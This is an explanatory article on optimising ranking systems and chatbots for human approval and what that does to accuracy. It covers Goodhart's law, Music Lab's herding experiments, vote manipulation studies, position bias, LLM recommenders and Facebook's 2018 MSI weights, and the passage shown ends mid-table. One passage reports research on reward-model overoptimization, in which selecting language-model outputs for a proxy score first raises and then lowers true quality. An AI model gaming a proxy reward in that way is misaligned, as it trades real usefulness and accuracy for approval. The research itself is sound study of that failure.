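# Human Preference as an Optimisation Target in Ranking Systems and Generative AI, and Its Effects on Information Quality

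## What it means to optimise for human preference

Many systems that decide what people read and watch learn from what people seem to like. A social network orders posts by how likely each user is to click on, reply to or share them. A video site suggests what similar viewers watched. Chatbot companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train the chatbot to write more answers like the preferred one. In each case, a measure of human approval is the *optimisation target*, the quantity that engineers build or train the system to increase. They measure approval through *engagement* (recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits) or by asking people for a judgement.

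Approval is a *proxy* that engineers measure in place of something they want but cannot measure as easily, such as usefulness. Information quality (how accurate, well supported, complete and calibrated content is) differs from both, and an article can rate high on approval and low on information quality, or the reverse. The main question is how closely approval still tracks information quality once a system optimises strongly for approval across millions of people.

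### The loop behind a feed and a chatbot

A feed and a chatbot go through the same cycle. The system shows people something and records how they react. A statistical model learns from those records to predict reactions to items nobody has reacted to yet. The system then shows, or in the chatbot's case writes, whatever the model predicts will get the best reactions, and the new reactions become the data for the next round.

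The social network X has published code that shows in unusual detail how a feed optimises for human preference. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that X's software estimates the probability of 15 reactions to each candidate post, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, and combines them into a weighted score. The weights can determine which of two posts ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.11, so it ranks lower even though it is twice as likely to be liked.

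Meta trains the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the chatbot model. After each release, the team logged conversations and trained one model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes and another to predict a thumbs-up. Both helped to select training examples for the next chatbot. The main training signal came from paid annotators who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, because the team found users' own reactions too noisy to use as the main signal. Each new chatbot then went through a seven-day *A/B test*, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch raised engagement, the best of them by 19.4% on the team's measure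 of depth. Unlike a feed, which can only select from what people have posted, a chatbot can write new replies to match predicted preferences.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes several meanings of "the platform maximises engagement". The ranking formula may include predicted clicks. The decision to launch a change may depend on one or two weeks of A/B testing, a team's yearly goal on a comparison with users who never received the change, and the company's own goal on how many people open the app each day. A company can therefore rank content largely by predicted clicks even if its main goal is return visits.

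Engineers adopted these signals in stages. By the mid-1990s, collaborative filters were recommending messages and music based on the ratings of people with similar tastes, and in 1998 Google's founders ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, in effect treating each link as a vote. Clicks then gave search engines and shops far more evidence, because every visitor left some. YouTube first relied on overall popularity, then on clicks. In 2012 it switched to viewing time, first for suggested videos in March and then for search results in October (Tubefilter, *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched*, 2012). Facebook added its like button in 2009, and Instagram and Twitter gave up purely chronological feeds in 2016. From 2017, AI researchers trained models on people's choices between two outputs, and by 2022 OpenAI was using such comparisons to train InstructGPT,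 a forerunner of ChatGPT.

### The case for preference

Developers optimise for human preference largely because data on it is cheap to collect. Platforms record clicks automatically, in every language and on every topic, whereas fact-checkers and physicians must be paid by the hour. Comparisons between answers cost more than clicks, but do not require experts.

A better argument than cost is that people know their own purposes, and a system that ignores their reactions has to rely on somebody else's idea of what is good for them. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of the workshop paper, grants in an interview by Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Experiments show at least that people use products more when those products respond to their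 reactions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

Preference also reflects qualities that nobody has a test for, such as whether a joke is funny, whether an explanation suits this reader, or whether an answer addresses what the user meant. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked for this kind of information in the complaints people make during a chat. They had models revise faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the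 problem, an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers, preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases.

Those figures may be unreliable because a model also judged whether each fault was gone, and human annotators agreed with its judgements on the real conversations only slightly better than chance. Agreement was strong on a second set of answers, which the researchers had deliberately made worse. The judge did better on that set, but still chose the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. However, a model with prior information about the fault wrote the complaints in that set, so the result shows the value of a precise, correct complaint but not how often users make one.

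### What a reaction records

Economists distinguish between *revealed preference*, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want, and *stated preference*, which is what they say they want when asked. Most ranking systems rely on revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why this can be a problem through the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want, or may be making things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be safe.

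Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. Each item has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next item. The reflective self decides whether to leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. If *p* is zero, the average session lasts 1/(1−*q*) items, and longer sessions mean more satisfied users. If *p* is above zero, the user views an average of *p*/(1−*p*) further items after having had enough. That is one unwanted item if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. A platform that records only session length cannot tell whether *q* or *p* has risen.

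The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it can anticipate this. Engagement may therefore climb for a while, then collapse when the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues' theory doesn't estimate how much real use is unwanted, but it gives a reason to trust return visits more than minutes spent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes roughly this approach, playing down time spent and clicks and tracking whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. However, people can keep returning to a source that misinforms them.

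Asking people directly removes some of the ambiguity. Surveys can also go to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority produces most of the clicks. But few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers. At one platform in the workshop, the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Wording also matters, since "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can draw quite different replies.

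It also matters whose approval a system counts. A feed can predict each person's preferences separately, while a chatbot's developer usually pools many people's judgements into a single standard, which reflects those people's tastes. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) argues that if a chatbot were trained on the preferences of people mostly from a community keen on healthy living, it would probably favour diet and exercise over statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Its users might be delighted with this advice, but their approval would not show that it benefits patients.

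The same gap appears whenever people like an answer that they cannot check. One of the spoiled answers in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a database command for deleting inactive accounts but left out the condition that limits the deletion to those accounts, so the command would delete every account. The answer reads as smoothly as the correct one, and a user who needs to ask for the command would find the error hard to notice.

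### The parts of information quality

That faulty command is a failure of completeness, one of the four parts of information quality.

*Accuracy* is the share of claims that are true. To measure it, a checker splits a text into separate claims and compares each with a reliable source. To measure *support*, the checker opens each cited source and judges whether it backs the sentence that cites it. Even a true claim can have a citation that doesn't support it. To measure *completeness*, someone who knows the subject first lists what a good answer must contain, and graders then count what is missing. Without the list, graders tend to overlook the same gaps as other readers.

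*Calibration* is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true. If only 60% are, the source is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If a source makes ten claims with 90% confidence and six are true, it scores 0.33. If it had stated 60% confidence in the same claims, it would have scored 0.24.

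These parts can conflict. A writer who adds doubtful details to make a text more complete will make it less accurate. Platforms use the word "quality" more loosely, for almost any score that an item keeps regardless of who views it, including scores for spam, nudity or copied material. A higher quality score on a platform therefore doesn't prove that accuracy has improved.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

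Take ten invented articles with appeal scores from 1 to 10. Their accuracy, as the percentage of claims that survive checking, runs in the same order 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 80, 50 and 20. The dullest articles are careless work all round. Better reporting makes an article both more appealing and more accurate, up to a point, and the last few owe their appeal to exaggeration. An editor who keeps only the most appealing articles gets these averages:

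| Articles kept | Average appeal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Top 8 | 6.5 | 62.5% |
| Top 6 | 7.5 | 65% |
| Top 4 | 8.5 | 60% |
| Top 2 | 9.5 | 35% |
| Top 1 | 10 | 20% |

Selecting for appeal improves accuracy up to a point, after which stronger selection reduces it. An editor who had tested the proxy only on the seven least appealing articles would have found that each extra point of appeal came with ten more points of accuracy, and would have had no warning of the decline.

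Ordinary noise in the proxy does not cause this fall in accuracy. If appeal were accuracy plus random error, with both following bell curves of equal spread, half of every gain in appeal would be a gain in accuracy, and accuracy would keep rising. The fall requires another factor, such as a quality that has little effect on the appeal of ordinary articles but dominates among the most appealing ones. Rare, very large errors can also cause it, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a result in which such errors make optimisation first useless and then harmful.

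Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in scores for language models. A *reward model* predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. With this method, the large model's score, treated as the true score, followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* grows as selection moves the answers further from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. They chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then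 predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

Training the small reward models on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced its decline. But the large model that assigned the true score had itself learned from human preferences, so the peak of the curve represents the highest approval reached. The experiment did not measure accuracy.

On a real platform the articles also change, because authors see what wins and make more of it. Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured clicks, which rewarded videos with enticing thumbnails. When YouTube explained its switch to viewing time, it gave the example "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" The switch immediately cut views by 20%. Some creators then shortened their videos to keep a larger share of viewers to the end, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would work, because it was optimising the length of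 the whole viewing session. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this measure is ambiguous, and YouTube later added surveys, counting time as valuable only when a viewer gave the video four or five stars.

There is disagreement about how often low-quality content attracts more attention. Many of the workshop's participants had found that engagement and quality conflict, especially in political and health content. YouTube reports no evidence that borderline content, its term for material that comes close to breaking its rules, is more engaging on average. Results can depend on how long a test runs. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for one group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

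YouTube stopped relying on viewers' reactions alone for factual subjects. Some people report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend those videos. For news and information, trained evaluators assess a speaker's expertise and reputation and whether the content is inaccurate or misleading, with doctors advising on health. YouTube uses the evaluators' scores to train a model that rates the rest of the videos.

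## Music Lab: how visible popularity changes what people choose

A click or rating is weaker evidence of quality when the person giving it has already seen how others reacted. The size of this effect is hard to measure on a real platform, because a song may have topped the chart on merit, and there is no second run of the same market for comparison. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same music market several times.

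Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers took a random sample of about 200 bands from the paying members of a music-hosting site, dropped those with a following, and invited the rest to contribute a song. A student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands that took part. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. They could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

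The site randomly placed a fifth of the participants in an independent condition, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first.

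Music Lab measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition, where participants could not copy one another. This share reflects the song's appeal to those participants, not its information quality.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and more in the second experiment than in the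 first.

Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but "any other result was possible". Watts later gave the example, in the *New York Times Magazine*, of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th of 48 in the independent condition, first in one world and 40th in another.

Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each, because the audience changed from 36% to 74% female. The ranked list also combined the influence of download counts with that of position on the page. The setting was artificial, with at least half of the participants playing no more than one song.

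### Two equal songs in an urn

Copying can produce different winners even when the songs are equally good. In a simple model, an urn starts with one ball for song A and one for song B. Each newcomer draws a ball at random, downloads that song, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. The chance of choosing A therefore always equals A's share of the balls.

The five runs below use the decimals of π, taken two at a time, as random numbers from 00 to 99. The newcomer chooses A if the number is below A's percentage share of the balls. The last column uses the same numbers for people who cannot see past choices and who pick A whenever the number is below 50.

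| Run | A–B after 5 choices | A–B after 20 choices | A–B after 20 choices, without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | 13–7 | 12–8 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 7–13 | 10–10 |
| 3 | 4–1 | 19–1 | 12–8 |
| 4 | 4–1 | 19–1 | 12–8 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 12–8 | 8–12 |

In each run with copying, the song that led after five choices also led after twenty. Anyone who saw only the third run would conclude that A was much better than the other song.

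Lopsided results are common under this rule. After three choices, the chance of three downloads for A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two for A and one for B can happen in three orders, each with a chance of 1/12, so the chance of that score is also 1/4. All possible scores are equally likely after any number of choices, and after 20 choices there are 21 of them. One song therefore gets at least 15 of the 20 downloads in 57% of runs, compared with 4% if people choose independently.

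Now suppose that A is better, so each of its past downloads influences people more than one of B's, but B starts ahead by 90 downloads to 10. Ignoring chance, A catches up after about 1,500 more choices if its downloads have twice the influence of B's. If they have only 10% more influence, it takes about 600 billion choices. Copying can therefore hide a small difference in quality almost permanently, even when a large one would still show.

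### False charts and false votes

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the real chart, showing the most popular song with the lowest download count and the least popular with the highest, and then let the market continue. The false popularity became real for most songs, but the very best songs eventually recovered, so the market as a whole did not settle into the false order. The false chart also weakened the link between songs' appeal and their success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

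A single false vote can also have an effect. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news-discussion site. The results appeared in *Science* in 2013, and MIT News described the experiment at the time. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 95,290 of the comments received no artificial vote. The other 6,000 or so got a random upvote or downvote immediately after posting.

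When a comment received a random upvote, the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment given no random vote, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A random downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two cancelled out. The upvote effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

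Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that upvoted comments drew in more generous voters without changing anyone's mind. The researchers could follow the same users over time, and groups of them gave a larger proportion of upvotes when they saw that a comment already had one. Placement can't explain the result either, because the site did not sort comments by popularity, as *Meta*, a post about voting on the forum LessWrong, points out.

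Reddit does sort by score, and there the pattern was different. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to posts and comments over several months and checked the scores four days later:

| Random vote | Posts: change in final score | Comments: change in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.02% | No significant change |
| Downvote | −5.15% | −37.4% |

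A few very high scores can swing an average on Reddit, and the differences were clearest after the researchers removed the top 1%. Still, the large loss for downvoted comments contradicts the idea that crowds reliably correct unfair negative votes. The most likely reason is that a downvote also moves a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default.

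### Position and retraining

Position bias is people's tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. Suppose that, of 100 visitors to a page, 80 look at the first result and 16 click on it, while 10 look at the tenth and 4 click on it. A system that counts clicks will rate the first result four times as highly, even though only 20% of those who saw it clicked on it, compared with 40% for the tenth.

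Engineers can correct for this by dividing each result's clicks by the share of people who saw it. To estimate that share, they usually have to shuffle some results, which gives some users a worse page. The correction also makes scores more sensitive to chance. Each click on the tenth result now counts as ten, so a single accidental click can change its score substantially.

Complete shuffling removes the bias more directly. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg in which people rated posts in various orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it showed people a lot of uninteresting material, and engagement fell. Ranking by popularity gave inconsistent winners, much as in the second Music Lab experiment.

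Retraining carries these distortions forward. A recommender's logs contain reactions only to items it showed, so items nobody saw are hard to distinguish from items nobody wanted. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that popular items also appear in more recorded interactions, so they produce more updates to the model and gain disproportionate weight. This extra weight adds to their lead in the next round.

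*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of popularity bias: how popular the recommended items are, how far recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how far they depart from a user's own mix of hits and obscure items. A listener who plays only hits and is recommended only hits experiences no bias in the third sense, although obscure musicians may still lose out.

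Most of the team work at Amazon Music, and their correction aims to match each user's own mix of popular and obscure items. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to popularity, then shifts each user's recommendations along it by an amount that depends on that user's history, without retraining the model. Across several datasets, the method brought recommendations closer to users' habits while preserving recommendation quality, and it offered a better trade-off between the two than the other corrections the team tried. However, an earlier recommender may have shaped those habits. A listener who has never come across obscure music will have a history full of hits, and the method will treat that as a taste for hits.

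### Recommenders and search assistants built on language models

A language model can recommend films or books without training on a platform's clicks, so its suggestions might not depend on the platform's past rankings. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026), by Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, reports tests on books, films and music in which the now outdated ChatGPT-4 matched or beat traditional systems at balancing novelty and diversity. ChatGPT did particularly well for new users, about whom a traditional system knows little. But the researchers excluded any suggestion missing from their catalogue, so the scores cover only some of its recommendations.

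*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared the share of less popular items among models' correct and incorrect predictions, and concluded that the models still favour popular items. These models learned from text written by people, who write more about what is already famous.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, looked for the same effect in shopping advice. They put 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport in Italy to assistants from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for it on Google. The most popular fifth of brands received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand.

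Letting the assistants search the web did not reduce their bias toward popular brands. With or without search, a brand that people looked up ten times as often appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. One reason may be that assistants sometimes put well-known names into their search queries before reading any pages. In travel, GPT-5.5's first search already included the brand's name for 45% of the mentions of the most popular brands, compared with 7% for the least popular. Adding a short description of the buyer's circumstances and budget weakened the bias by roughly 10% to 20%, though one of the three descriptions had no statistically significant effect.

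Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that popular brands may simply be better, so they ran a second experiment in which the product stayed the same. Four models ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed only the names on one of them. The page's average rank fell from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. Rewriting the page in a more authoritative or better organised style, without changing the facts, moved it by only about 0.02 places. However, a more famous real brand did no better than a less famous one, so the extra mentions of famous brands in ordinary answers could still come partly from better products.

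*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that AI search engines spread their citations more evenly across websites than Google and Bing did. The study ran 55,936 queries through six AI engines and the two traditional ones, and 37% of all the sites appeared only in the AI engines' answers. Every AI engine except ChatGPT also cited less visited sites than Google did. The median site ranked 3,805th in web traffic for Gemini, 746th for Google and 713th for ChatGPT.

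The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared AI engines with ordinary search, whereas Monaco and colleagues compared famous brands with average ones, without an ordinary search engine as a baseline. Although the AI engines cited less popular sources, as a group they did no better than Google and Bing on one rating service's credibility scores, and Gemini scored lowest. The AI engines also gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, against 10.3 for the traditional engines, which leaves readers fewer sources to check.

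### When popularity is good evidence

Popularity can be better evidence than any one person's opinion if people judge independently and most of them know something about the subject. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of picking the more accurate of two articles. If they decide separately, the majority picks it about 98% of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If the other 100 copy the first person, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous.

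*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how a superior option can recover from a small minority share even when some people follow the crowd. If enough others choose what is best regardless of its popularity, their choices give the followers a reason to switch, and the better option may eventually take the lead. This fits the recovery of the best songs after Salganik and Watts inverted the chart. Such a recovery requires that people can recognise the better option when they try it, as they can with a song they enjoy.

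A platform can keep people's votes partly independent by hiding scores until they have voted. Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman, cited by Glenski and Weninger, compared a site that did this with one that showed earlier ratings. On the site with visible ratings, new opinions tended to reinforce earlier ones and became more extreme. But newcomers can't use hidden scores to decide what is worth their time.

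Hiding scores does not give voters knowledge they lack. If a persuasive error leaves each of the 101 people with a 40% chance of picking the more accurate article, and they vote independently, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time. Adding voters will lower that chance further.

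## Facebook's 2018 News Feed: points for likes, comments and angry reactions

From early 2018, Facebook ranked posts in its News Feed largely by how many comments, reshares and emoji reactions it predicted they would attract. A download or an upvote usually means that someone liked the item, but people also comment on posts to argue with them. A hostile comment could count as much towards a post's ranking as a grateful one.

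Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced it in January 2018 as a way to strengthen ties between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. According to internal documents, Facebook also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, that people had been sharing fewer posts of their own for years, and that staff feared users would eventually leave.

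Most of what outsiders know about the 2018 change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021.

### From points to a ranking

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, gives the weights from an internal note of December 21, 2017. A like was worth 1 point; an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, 5; a reply to an event invitation, 15; and a "significant" comment, message or reshare, 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only through a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points, except that they list event replies at both 5 and 30.

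The team had little more than a month to choose these weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who interacted with them than how. It also looked at experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and estimated how many extra posts their authors would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note mentions no survey about what the posts or comments contained.

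Facebook's software built each feed by applying these weights to predicted reactions, as X's does. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article, explains that Facebook recalculated every available post's score each time a user refreshed the feed. The company has said its predictions can draw on more than 10,000 signals. Another component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore move up one person's feed because it would probably start an argument among other people.

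Suppose a town correctly reports that its tap water is safe, and someone else falsely claims that the town is hiding poison in it. The table applies the early 2018 weights to invented predictions for every 1,000 viewers:

| Predicted interaction | Points each | Accurate post | False post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 likes = 60 points | 20 likes = 20 points |
| Angry reactions | 5 | None | 30 reactions = 150 points |
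| Reshares without text | 5 | 4 reshares = 20 points | 10 reshares = 50 points |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments = 60 points | 15 comments = 450 points |
| Total | | 140 points | 670 points |

The accurate post gets three times as many likes as the false one but only about a fifth of the points. The false post's 15 comments supply two-thirds of its score, and they would count the same if they all explained that the claim was false. If angry reactions had no weight, the false post would still have 520 points. If only strangers interacted with it, the multiplier of 0.3 would reduce its score to 201, still more than the accurate post's unreduced score.

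Real scores also included penalties for content that Facebook's systems judged harmful, but these could fail. An average post scored a few hundred points. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. A common penalty halved a post's score, which still left these posts at the top of the feed.

### What publishers, parties and researchers reported

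The change slowed the fall in comments, and company tests in August 2018 found that it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook declined, but a November 2019 research note described by Metz lists it among the measures that rose. But by April 2018 the company had found that the new target was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased the number of visits.

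In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined. But one internal memo reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the weight given to comments and reshares more than cancelled out this benefit.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive material was spreading best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He also mentioned junk science and disturbing news, and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had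 fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

In November 2018, a Facebook researcher checked part of this complaint and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. A publisher would learn from its own statistics that negative comments and clicks go together. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, because a shocking story may attract both.

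Political parties also said that the new ranking pushed them towards negative posts. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. However, the parties were explaining their own conduct, which they might prefer to blame on somebody else. Outside data show that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, but the clashes could account for much of that increase.

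Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or low-quality political news, toxic political posts, and health misinformation, including anti-vaccine posts. Some users may have meant these reactions as disapproval. Zuckerberg had once encouraged people to use the angry emoji for things they disliked, although this would make Facebook show more posts of that kind.

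Angry reactions were a small part of the total. A 2020 document counted 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points and love reactions 55 billion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises Merrill and Oremus for concentrating on anger when the fivefold weight applied to all five new emoji. That is a fair description of the formula, but Facebook ranked individual posts, so a reaction that was rare overall could still determine the position of posts that received many of them.

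A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage.

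### Cutting the weights

Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction in stages, from five likes in 2017 to four in 2018, one and a half in 2020, and finally zero. Merrill and Oremus date the last cut to September 2020, while Metz quotes an internal post announcing it for around October 1. At the same time, Facebook raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

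In 2019, staff had proposed a lower weight for anger, but managers rejected the idea at the last minute because they did not want to treat some emotions as better than others. One employee argued that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. An accurate report of a bribe will also make people angry, so ignoring anger cannot separate true reports from false ones. The team that later chose zero considered public relations as well as data, and a planning document from July 2020 shows that it asked communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

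After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had never been a trade-off between reducing this content and keeping users active. They don't say how large the reductions were, and because Facebook adjusted other weights in the same round, the change to the angry reaction may not account for all of the improvement.

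Downstream MSI was harder to remove. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was thus using MSI both to rank posts and to judge changes to the ranking, so a change that prevented angry exchanges would count as a loss of meaningful interactions.

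The limit to civic and health posts also depended on software that could recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, says the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. It describes a one-month trial in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users in the test groups and 1% in a control group. The trial compared three measures that did not require identifying a post's subject: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demoting reshares of reshares, and removing the prediction of downstream shares for all posts. The document says each has "proven effects" on misinformation but gives no figures.

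### The 2020 experiment with a chronological feed

If ranking posts by predicted reactions spreads bad information, switching the ranking off should reduce that spread. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to test this during the 2020 US election, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). From September 24 to December 23, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranked feed. Participants also answered up to five surveys.

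The chronological feed cut time spent on Facebook by about a fifth and changed what people saw there, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
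| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

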